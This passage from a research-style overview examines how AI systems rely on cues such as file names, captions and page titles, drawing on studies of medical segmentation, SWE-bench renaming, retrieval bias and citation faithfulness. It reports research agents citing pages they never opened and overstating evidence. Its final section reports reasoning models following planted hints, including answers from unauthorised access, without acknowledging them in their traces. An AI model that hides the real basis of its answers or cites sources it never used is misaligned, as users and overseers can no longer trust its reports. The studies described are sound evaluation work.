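A baseline comes closer to measuring a model's use of cues if it predicts the model's answers, right or wrong. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *They Are Not the Same*, built such baselines for models trained to identify which remark in a conversation caused a speaker's emotion. For each model, they fitted simple predictors that received only features such as the distance between two remarks, whether the same person made both, their lengths, the emotion labels and how many words the remarks shared, but not the remarks.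 These features were not completely separate from the content, since counting shared words requires the text.

These predictors matched the models' yes-or-no decisions with an AUC of 0.833 to 0.855. They reproduced the models' rankings of the remarks less well, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.61.

A high AUC does not prove that a model relied on distance or shared words. Causes usually come shortly before the emotion, so even a model that read every remark and always chose correctly would be fairly predictable from distance. One way to check is to train the same kind of predictor on the correct labels. If the model's choices are much easier to predict than the correct labels, the model may be giving distance too much weight.

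In examining the models' errors, Pan and colleagues compared causes of an emotion from much earlier in the conversation with nearby remarks that shared words with the emotional remark but had nothing to do with the emotion. On average, the models gave higher scores to the unrelated remarks. Pan and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show that the models ignore the content. The two kinds of remark also differ in ways other than distance and shared words, and only an experiment that changes the cue itself can separate these influences.

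### Changing one word of a caption

In one experiment in the medical caption study, the researchers gave a published model, MedCLIPSeg, the same images with different captions. They scored each outline the model drew from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one (the Dice score). The neutral caption was "a medical image".

| Test set | Neutral caption | Another image's caption | Own caption |
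|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG (colonoscopy) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| CVC-300 (colonoscopy) | 65.3 | 79.5 | 80.8 |
| BKAI-IGH (colonoscopy) | 54.6 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| BUSI (breast ultrasound) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 85.7 |

On CVC-300, a caption from the wrong image worked almost as well as the right one. Of the 60 captions in that test set, 58 contain the word "small", so a swapped caption is nearly always right about the size. The swapped caption also corrects the model's general tendency to mark too much of the image as diseased when it has only the neutral caption. On BUSI, swapped captions did harm because some images contain no lesion and their captions state this.

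To find out which words mattered, the researchers used two measures that would work equally well on the parts of a file name. Let *D* be the average score with a given caption. Then

sufficiency = (*D* with only the word − *D* with the neutral caption) / (*D* with the full caption − *D* with the neutral caption)

necessity = (*D* with the full caption − *D* without the word) / (*D* with the full caption − *D* with the neutral caption).

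On the five colonoscopy test sets, the size word alone recovered 84% to 98% of the caption's benefit, and deleting only that word removed 52% to 77% of it. The second range is lower because the remaining words partly repeat the information in the size word. The colour word alone did worse than the neutral caption. Calling the polyp a "rock" made no difference to the score.

Changing "small" to "large" made the model mark roughly four times as much of the image on average. Words not in the training captions, such as "tiny" and "enormous", had the effects their meanings suggest. So this model responded to the meaning of the cue and not merely to its presence.

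The CVC-300 result also shows that a low score from a cue-only baseline does not prove that a benchmark is free of leaks. The captions had an R² of only 0.24, because the same size word appears in almost every caption and so cannot explain why one lesion is larger than another. Yet that word alone supplied 86% of the caption's benefit to the model.

Training with the size word also seems to have made models worse at reading the images. When the researchers retrained MedCLIPSeg on captions without it, the models scored 2.4 points higher on colonoscopy images with the neutral caption than models retrained on the full captions. The gap was 11.3 points on chest X-rays, where the equivalent cue is a phrase listing the affected parts of the lungs. Neither group was trained on the neutral caption, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the difference. More likely, a model learns less about size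 from the image when the caption supplies it. This fits the argument of Ahmed and colleagues that a model has little need to use the image when the questions are predictable.

### Renaming files and functions in code

Program code is well suited to cue tests because most names in a program do not affect what it does. If a programmer renames the function "sort_ascending" to "f17" throughout a program, the program works as before. If the new name is "sort_descending", the function still sorts in ascending order, so a model's answer that it sorts in descending order is based on the name.

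*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists a 2024 study in which random and misleading names both harmed code search and the detection of duplicate code, and misleading names were often worse. This is what one would expect if models take meaning from names, because a random name is unhelpful but doesn't suggest a wrong meaning. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that changing the names in a program can change models' conclusions about it, even though the program behaves the same. It does not conclude that models should ignore names, which are useful but not guaranteed to be correct.

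In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent gets a real bug report from an open-source project and has to fix the code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the bug report and the project's name, and tested whether they could identify the file that needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, they were right up to 76% of the time, although the projects had about 760 files on average. On projects outside SWE-bench, they were right at most 53% of the time.

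Sometimes the report itself reveals the file. For example, one report about a machine-learning library includes the line "from sklearn import linear_model", which points to the right part of the project. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy on only the reports without file paths or import statements.

Even 53% is far better than picking a file at random, so models can often work out a path from the bug report and their knowledge of how programmers organise projects. The extra 23 points on SWE-bench Verified suggest that they have also memorised something about those projects or their bugs. In a related test, models wrote code to replace deleted functions, and up to 35% of five-token sequences matched the original on SWE-bench, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks. But file names may be more predictable in some projects than in others, and the 76% and 53% are best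 results, which may come from different models.

None of this is proxy substitution, because the prompt asked the models to guess. It raises the question of whether agents rely on familiar names when they do have the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by disguising the projects while leaving the bugs in place. They made four changes:

1. They reworded the bug report.
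2. They renamed the project's files, folders, functions and other components. "QuerySet", for example, became "LedgerSuite" throughout. A translation layer showed the agent the new names and converted its commands back, so the original program could still run.
3. They changed the order of functions within the relevant files.
4. They rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same way, bug included.

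The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that agents using three of the models solved.

| Model | Original | Report reworded | Components renamed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, had its score fall from 56.7% to 42.3% under all four changes, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems that models seemed to remember best, so its larger drop can't be compared with the others.

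However, the new names had meanings of their own. "Ledger" suggests accounting, whereas a QuerySet is a set of database results. Renaming may have worsened the agents' performance in two ways, by hiding names they had memorized and by giving them misleading ones. A version with meaningless names, such as "Class0417", would help separate the two effects.

Chen and colleagues address this with a control experiment on 110 problems that arose after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which the model could not have memorised. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their conclusion that the disguise does not make problems harder, but 19 is a small number. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer problems with the disguise. The same proportion here would be four or five problems, a difference small enough that random variation could easily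 mask it.

The agents also took more actions. With renaming alone, DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 98 actions per problem, up from 46. Chen and colleagues analysed two models' actions under the full disguise and found that more than 80% of the extra actions went on exploring the project rather than editing or testing the code. One agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. It had apparently been using the familiar names to decide where to look, which is a proper use of a cue, and it could still understand the code once it found the right place.

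Agents often struggle to find the code they need to fix. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 bugs that the leading SWE-bench submissions consistently failed to fix, although the models had seen the fixes before. In 16 cases, the agents had not located the faulty code. Accuracy can therefore drop after renaming because the agent fails to find the relevant code, not only because it fails to read it. A tester can distinguish the two by giving the agent the right file under its new name.

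Chen and colleagues also used the disguise on 144 questions about three projects, a task closer to answering from documents. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, mostly because of the renaming, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash's barely changed (73.0 to 72.4). DeepSeek again explored more, taking 35 actions per question instead of 24. A system may depend on a cue only because looking further takes more actions, and a tester who limits the number of actions could find more reliance on cues than one who does not.

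### Changing the stated author or source

An author's or publisher's name is a harder cue to test because it can properly affect whether a reader believes a passage. It should not affect what the reader thinks the passage says, so the tester needs to ask about belief and meaning separately.

Suppose a passage states that a drug shortened hospital stays by two days. The tester presents it to the system as coming from a medical journal, from the manufacturer's press office, or from no stated source. When asked how much shorter the stays were according to the passage, the system should answer two days each time. If it gives a smaller figure for the press release, the label has distorted its reading. When asked how confident a doctor should be that the drug works, the system may reasonably give different answers for different sources. The tester then has to judge whether the difference is the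 right size, much as Wu and Xiao did with proxies for patients' risk.

An unchanged answer to the second question can be a bad sign, because a system that gives equal weight to a careful source and a careless one is ignoring relevant evidence.

Every passage should appear under every label. If the journal label appears only on passages from journals, the tester cannot separate the label's effect from the effect of the writing. The labels also have to be plausible, since a system might treat a legal memo as misfiled if it carries a catering manager's name. Invented authors, like invented companies, are useful because the model has learned nothing about them. A model might summarise an essay under a famous economist's name by repeating what that economist usually argues. If the summary still departs from the essay when the author is invented and described only as "an economist", the profession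 is the more likely cue.

### Neutral naming as a safeguard

Testers who do not need to measure a cue's effect can remove the cue. The benchmark in *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* did this with neutral names. Gemma 4 E2B, a small general-purpose model, was right on 94.05% of 2,000 simulated images, about the same as a specialised detector (92.85%).

The results on real telescope data also suggest that no label was leaking. Two versions of Gemma found only 27.0% and 28.5% of 600 known bursts. They found 84% to 85% of those with a clear trace in the image, but just 1% of those with no detectable trace. A model getting the labels from an overlooked cue would probably have found many of the invisible bursts too.

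If someone numbers all the bursts before the noise, even neutral names like "sample_000012.png" and "sample_001950.png" reveal the class to a system that notices the pattern, so the files should be numbered in random order. Other cues can remain after the renaming. The images in one class might be larger, or the prompt might name the dataset, which raised accuracy in the tests by Asadi and colleagues.

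Hiding the file names in the radio-burst benchmark removed almost no legitimate evidence, because names that reveal the class would not exist in real use. In many office tasks, however, file names are legitimate evidence. If a folder contains "lease_draft.pdf" and "lease_signed_2026.pdf" and the user asks what the current rent is, the names and dates help show which document applies. A system that receives the files as "doc_0417.pdf" and "doc_0562.pdf" may be unable to answer, and its failure would reveal little about how it reads leases.

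A test with neutral names also evaluates a system under different conditions from those it will be used in. An agent working on a well-known open-source project benefits from the familiar names, so its score on a disguised version understates how well it will do. A company's private code has unfamiliar but informative names, and neither the original nor the disguised version of SWE-bench matches this. The cues in a test should be about as accurate as the cues in practice. The medical captions did not meet this standard, because the benchmark gave an exact measurement for almost every lesion, whereas a doctor's note that a lesion is "large" is an uncertain judgement and is often missing.

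A company can use the figures from the invented audit of 200 questions to weigh the benefit of keeping file names against the harm. The system was right 90% of the time with informative names, 84% with neutral ones and 61% with misleading ones. Suppose that 95% of the company's file names match their contents and the rest mislead. Out of 1,000 questions, keeping the names would produce 57 more correct answers on the 950 accurately named files (6% of 950) and about 12 fewer on the other 50 (23% of 50). Keeping the names would improve overall accuracy unless more than about 21% of them were misleading. But accuracy is not the only consideration, because if the system attributes those 12 extra errors to the report, users cannot spot them without opening the files.

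## Whether a retrieval system read the sources it cites

A citation shows a user where to check a claim, but it doesn't prove that the system took the claim from the cited page. A system that searches the web can find the same claim in several places, or already have it from training, and then cite whichever page looks best.

### One question, three openings for substitution

Suppose a user asks a research assistant how much the revenue of Norcott, an invented company, fell in the third quarter of 2025. Cues or prior knowledge can take the place of the evidence at three stages:

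1. The retriever ranks the pages. A blog post titled "Norcott Q3 2025 revenue fall" comes first because its title repeats the question, although the post gives no figure. The company's quarterly filing comes eighth.
2. The model writes the answer. Each search result includes a snippet, a short extract from the page, and the snippet from a news story mentions a 5% fall. The model writes "5%" without opening any page. It could also have remembered the figure from training.
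3. The model adds a citation. It cites the filing, which looks the most official. The filing's table shows revenue falling from $4,000 million to $3,800 million, so a user who checks will find that it supports the claim.

A snippet is part of a page, so an answer taken from the snippet depends on at least some of the page's content. But the next sentence of the news story might explain that revenue fell only because Norcott had sold a division, and a model that read only the snippet would miss this.

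### What retrievers favour

Many systems use dense retrievers, which convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight retrievers on 250 questions, each paired with two documents. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document contained a sentence with the answer, surrounded by unrelated sentences, and the other mentioned the game three times but didn't name its publisher. The retrievers gave the document with the answer the higher score in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases.

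Retrievers do much better in ordinary searches, where pages rarely surround an answer with unrelated sentences. On a standard set of real questions, the six retrievers tested placed 41% to 75% of the relevant passages in their top ten results. The artificial pairs combined several weaknesses that the researchers had also measured separately. Other things being equal, the retrievers ranked passages higher if they were shorter, mentioned the subject earlier or more often, or spelled its name exactly as the question did.

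Fayyaz and colleagues did not test titles separately, but a title has most of these features. It is short, comes first and names the subject, often in the user's own words. These features help when titles are accurate, and in the earlier study, adding paper titles to the search index greatly improved retrieval. They also explain how the blog post about Norcott could outrank the filing.

Other details about a document can matter less. *AIRwaves at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a system that looks for the scientific paper behind a social media post. Adding authors' names to each title and abstract raised the ranking score from 0.602 to 0.609, and adding the journal's name raised it to 0.603. (Each post scores 1 if the correct paper is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second and so on, and 0 if it is below fifth. The ranking score is the average.) Some systems also re-rank the results, which can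 introduce another cue. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant whose re-ranking step promoted papers that were prominent in their field over papers that were relevant to the question.

A retriever's prior knowledge can also influence how it ranks passages. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found that eight retrievers favoured passages naming the answer each one rated likelier, even when the passage stated the wrong relation. For example, when asked where a composer was born, a retriever that rates Vienna as the likelier answer might favour a passage that says he died there.

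This bias can distort a replacement test. If a tester changes a fact to something unexpected, the edited page may drop out of the search results, and the model will give the old answer without having seen the edit. The tester can avoid this by supplying the passages directly to the model.

Training can reduce some of these biases. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight retrievers on documents with the evidence spread evenly between the beginning, middle and end. This made the retrievers 56% to 87% less sensitive to where the evidence appeared, and their overall performance remained competitive.

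A bad ranking can lead to a wrong answer. In the experiment by Fayyaz and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time when given the document that contained the evidence, but with the misleading document it did about as badly as with no document. When the researchers added a false answer to the misleading document, the retrievers always ranked it above the document with the evidence, and GPT-4o did worse than with no document.

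### When the passages do not contain the answer

A model can answer correctly even when its search doesn't retrieve enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is true. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify questions by whether their passages were sufficient, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. When the passages were insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly.

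Some of these were yes/no questions or choices between two bands, which a model can guess. In others, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model knew or inferred the rest. Models often knew the whole answer from training, but some correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions the model could answer without passages. The two AI judges, one for sufficiency and one for correctness, also made some mistakes.

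Supplying passages made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this fall is desirable, because many passages contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain it, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

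Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient, because the system would also withhold some correct answers. They instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. The policy is sensible if only accuracy matters, but it lets through correct answers that the passages don't support. If the system cites the passages for such an answer, checking the citations should reveal the lack of support.

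### Correct citations and faithful ones

The Norcott filing does support the claim, so checking whether a page supports a claim would not reveal what happened with that filing. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew the distinction between correct and faithful citations that later studies use. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct, the system retrieved the document, and the document causally affected the statement. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that seems to agree.

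A citation can also be wrong when the answer does depend on evidence. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, points out that a model can invent a citation even when its verdict depends on the real authority, and can name a real and accurate authority that had no effect on its verdict.

Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents to support it. Wallat and colleagues describe these citations as unfaithful by design. They therefore tested Command R+, a model with a better chance of being faithful because the company Cohere trained it to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. Its standard prompt has it list the documents it expects to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with citations.

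The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short statement from each answer, typically two to four tokens (words or pieces of words) such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
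4. The researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the statement.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The 57% figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited. The abstract describes it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but the test did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The two higher rates are also hard to interpret, because a model could reasonably cite a passage about penguins that now contains the words "Emperor penguin", or might have cited it on a second run even without those words. The 12% rate for random documents is the clearest evidence that Command R+ sometimes matched citations to words alone.

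In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an existing test and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also compared an ordinary model with three search agents that other developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. Two agents had about the same rate of unfaithful citations as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because the reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on which page the model used. The researchers had only free computing time on Kaggle, so their results may not apply to the largest models.

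Cues may also affect which page a system cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that cited addresses came from higher-ranked websites than the search results as a whole, especially when the model supplied an address from memory. The model might cite well-known sites because of their names, but those sites might also have better pages. *CITECHOICE* (2026) gives the model fixed copies of the pages and varies how they are presented, which could separate these explanations.

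### Testing one citation

According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. A tester can still investigate a single citation by saving the pages that the model received and changing one thing at a time. For the claim that Norcott's revenue fell by 5%, there are four useful tests:

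1. Delete the filing and ask again. If the model still answers 5%, it could have got the figure elsewhere.
2. Change third-quarter revenue in the filing to $3,720 million, a fall of 7%, and ask again. If the model now answers 7%, the claim follows the filing.
3. Add an irrelevant page with the same title as the filing. If the model cites this page for the claim, it is probably choosing citations by title.
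4. Compare the citation with the log of pages that the system opened.

As the table shows, changing the figure on every page can reveal whether a claim came from the news story or from the model's memory, which the first two tests cannot do.

| Test | Claim came from the filing | Claim came from the news story | Claim came from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the filing | changes or disappears | 5% | 5% |
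| Change the filing to 7% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Change every page to 7% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

*Cited but Unused* (2026) uses the last of these edits. It replaces a value throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and has the model answer again. The protocol discards answers that give both values or neither, and excludes values that appear in the question.

Because the titles change with the text, this protocol cannot show whether the model read a passage or only its title. A tester could find out by changing the text and leaving the title alone. The protocol also doesn't show which passage the model used, so a claim could count as drawn from the passages even though its citation names the wrong one.

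Deletion can make a faithful citation look unfaithful. If the filing and the news story both state the figure, a model that took it from the filing can give the same answer from the news story once the filing is gone. Wallat and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a faithful system may repeat its statement after such a change if it reaches the statement by another route. Editing the figure in the filing is more informative than deleting the filing, because the two pages then disagree and the model has to choose between them or report the conflict.

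A claim can also disappear by chance. In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, the model repeated the original statement in only 63% to 70% of cases, even though the documents it had cited were still available. This is another reason to repeat the test with nothing changed.

### Attribution by repeated deletion

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a way to measure how much each part of the material contributed to a statement. They distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to generate it, and their method looks for the second kind. It works as follows:

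1. Divide the material into parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, with each part equally likely to stay or go.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would generate its original statement from what remains, and convert this to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat this many times, then find a weight for each part so that a constant plus the weights of the parts present predicts the log odds as closely as possible.

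Here are invented results for the statement that Norcott's revenue fell by 5%. Each part is a whole page, and the four selections were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Pages kept | Probability of the statement | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, news story and blog post | 95% | 2.94 |
| Filing only | 10% | −2.20 |
| News story only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Blog post only | 5% | −2.94 |

Each page is present in two runs and absent from two, so its weight is the average log odds with the page minus the average without it. For the news story, this is

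(2.94 + 2.20)/2 − (−2.20 − 2.94)/2 = 5.14.

The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the filing and 0 for the blog post. Including the news story multiplies the odds of the statement by about 170 (e^5.14), while including the filing only doubles them. The model cited the filing, which supports the claim, but the news story contributed far more to the statement.

Random deletions also detect evidence that appears twice. Suppose two pages state the figure, and the probability of the statement is 95% with both pages, 93% with only one and 5% with neither. Deleting one page at a time lowers the log odds by only 0.36, so neither page seems to matter. Fitting weights to all four combinations gives each page a weight of 2.94, because one of those combinations has neither page.

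Real documents usually have too many sentences to test every combination. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32 combinations of deleted sentences from a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot find 98 separate weights from 32 results, so they used lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. Lasso works well when a statement depends on only a few sentences, as it usually did in their tests of summaries and answers to questions.

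They tried the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat the alternatives at identifying the sentences whose removal mattered most. One alternative, based on the model's attention to each sentence, did nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. They also planted instructions that changed the model's answer, so that they knew the cause, and the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

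A tester can treat each title, address and snippet as a separate part. A large weight for the title and almost none for the body would be strong evidence that the model relied on the title. If the claim stays probable whatever the tester deletes, the model probably took it from memory or the wording of the question. The method requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide. A tester can instead generate several answers after each deletion and count how often the claim appears, but this takes many more runs.

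### Cited pages that the system never opened

A system cannot have read a page that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. The other agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied almost three quarters of the pair's addresses per question, which implies that it invented about 13% of its own.

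Far more often, the page exists but the system did not open it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) compared the citations in research reports with the systems' logs. The table gives results for one of their four sets of research questions, ResearcherBench, and the range across all four.

| System | Cited links opened on ResearcherBench | Range across four sets |
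|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 217 of 294 (73.8%) | 29.4–73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 169 of 611 (27.7%) | 16.1–30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 of 496 (19.2%) | 8.9–19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 of 1,458 (2.3%) | 1.1–3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 1,277 (0.9%) | 0.2–2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 5 of 1,082 (0.5%) | 0–0.5% |

The figures for the OpenAI and Anthropic models are not directly comparable. OpenAI's search tool marks results that contain an opened page, and the researchers counted those marks. Counting only the recorded actions would have missed about three quarters of the opened pages. Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so outsiders can't tell how much of a page Claude saw in the search results. Sonnet's 2.3% is therefore the share of cited pages that the model fetched in full, and the model may have seen large parts of others.

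The evidence about Luna is clearer because its search results are readable. The median snippet was 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. For 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. QUEST opened most of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, but a separate model read them and passed the report-writing model extracts chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal, rather than the full pages.

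Singha Roy and colleagues also had a language model rate how far each claim overstated the evidence in the cited documents. Opening more pages did not always lead to more careful claims, since QUEST overstated the evidence about as often as Sonnet did on ResearcherBench. To test the effect of access directly, they gave Luna and Sonnet the full text of the pages each had cited and had them write new reports with web search turned off. This table shows the percentage of claims that materially overstated the evidence.

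| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and the same instructions | 12% | 25% |

Having the full text helped, but the models made much better use of it when they were instructed to state limits and disagreements. The percentages are rough, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to flag a claim.

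Even a complete log can show only that a system accessed a source, not that it used it. A system can request a page and receive an error, as in the tests with broken browsing tools, or the software can shorten the page before the model sees it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) distinguishes "exposure", when a paper appears in the search results, from "inspection", when the agent searches for evidence within it. In the system it examines, the software generally condenses older full text into summaries, so most of a paper that the agent inspected early on may be gone when it writes the answer. A model can also answer from memory even when it has the whole page in its context.

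If the log shows that the model never received any part of a cited page, either from search results or by opening the page, the citation cannot be faithful. Similarly, if the log shows that the assistant wrote "5%" in a draft before it opened the Norcott filing, the figure did not come from the filing, although the assistant may have used the filing to check it.

Some prompts let a system cite pages it hasn't opened. The agent prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) requires each citation to point to a snippet from the search results. The prompt in *CITECHOICE* forbids citing a snippet unless the model has also received the page's content. The two kinds of citation can look the same to a reader, so products should mark citations based only on a snippet.

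### Requiring exact quotations

A developer can require an exact quotation for every claim. Software can then catch invented quotations by checking whether the words appear on the cited page. The quotation also helps the user find the right passage in a long filing. If a matching 20-word quotation comes from the middle of a page and was not in the search snippet, the system almost certainly received the page's text, unless the model had memorised it.

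But a model can choose a quotation after it has chosen the answer. The research assistant could take "5%" from the news snippet, then open the Norcott filing and quote the two revenue figures. The quotation would be exact, but the claim would have come from the snippet.

Asking for the quotation before the answer only partly solves this, because the model may already favour an answer when it selects the quotation. In a stricter design, one model selects quotations and a second model answers using only the question and those quotations. The second model cannot use titles or snippets, but it can still use prior knowledge, and the first can select quotations that fit its guess. So a tester still needs to change the page. If the system quotes the new revenue figures but answers "5%", the quotation did not determine the answer.

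An exact quotation can also omit evidence against the claim. In one of the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, Luna favoured one way of generating images over another. One of the papers it cited reported that human judges preferred Emu3, a model of the favoured type, to a rival, SDXL. Luna could have quoted that result accurately and still left out a table in the same paper, in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test.

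Requiring quotations for and against each claim would make such omissions harder. Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent collect quotations that supported each claim and another collect quotations that limited or contradicted it. When Luna and Sonnet revised their reports with this evidence, their scores on expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 points when they received the full documents instead. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which may have helped them meet more of the criteria. But revising without new material made the reports about 50% to 60% longer and added only 0.4 and 1.1 points, so length alone does not explain the gains.

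## Whether the model's written reasoning reveals its source

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, just as it generates the answer, and can leave out a cue that determined the answer. For "2025_Q3_revenue_decline.pdf", the trace may not show whether the model took "fell" from the table or from the file name. Researchers have measured how often models leave out such cues by planting them and checking whether the traces mention them.

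### A hint in the metadata

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints at the answer. The questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor and a block of metadata, attached to the question, with a field containing the answer.

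Suppose a model answers C to a question about genetics. The researchers ask again with metadata that gives the answer as B. If the model stays with C or switches to D, they leave the question out of the score. If it switches to B, they count the hint as having influenced the answer and check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning. It does so if it writes "The metadata lists B, so I'll choose B", but not if it writes three paragraphs about inheritance and concludes B without mentioning the metadata.

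Now suppose they do this with 100 questions. The model switches to the hinted option on 30 and to one of the other two options on 8, and 12 of the 30 traces mention the hint. The acknowledgment rate is 12/30, or 40%. The 8 other changes suggest that some answers change by chance. If chance changes are equally likely to go to any new option, about 4 of the 30 switches were due to chance, and the corrected rate is 12/26, or 46%. Anthropic's study used a correction of this kind.

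According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates modestly and then stopped helping. When such training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

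The kind of hint also affected how often the model acknowledged it. In an earlier Anthropic test, cited in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint 60% of the time when it was someone's opinion, but never when it was grading code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that such rates were sensitive to small changes in how the hint was presented.

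### Twelve more models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. He scored the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged the traces that contained none.

| Hint | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
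|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's judgment, acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly.

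The scoring method made a large difference. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh by Claude's judgment (68.3%). Much of the gap in the professor row probably comes from traces that mention the hint without saying that the model relied on it, such as "the professor says B, but I should check." The panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so it could have missed acknowledgements near the end. One model's median trace was 3,818 tokens long. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), argues that such rates are not an objective property of a model.

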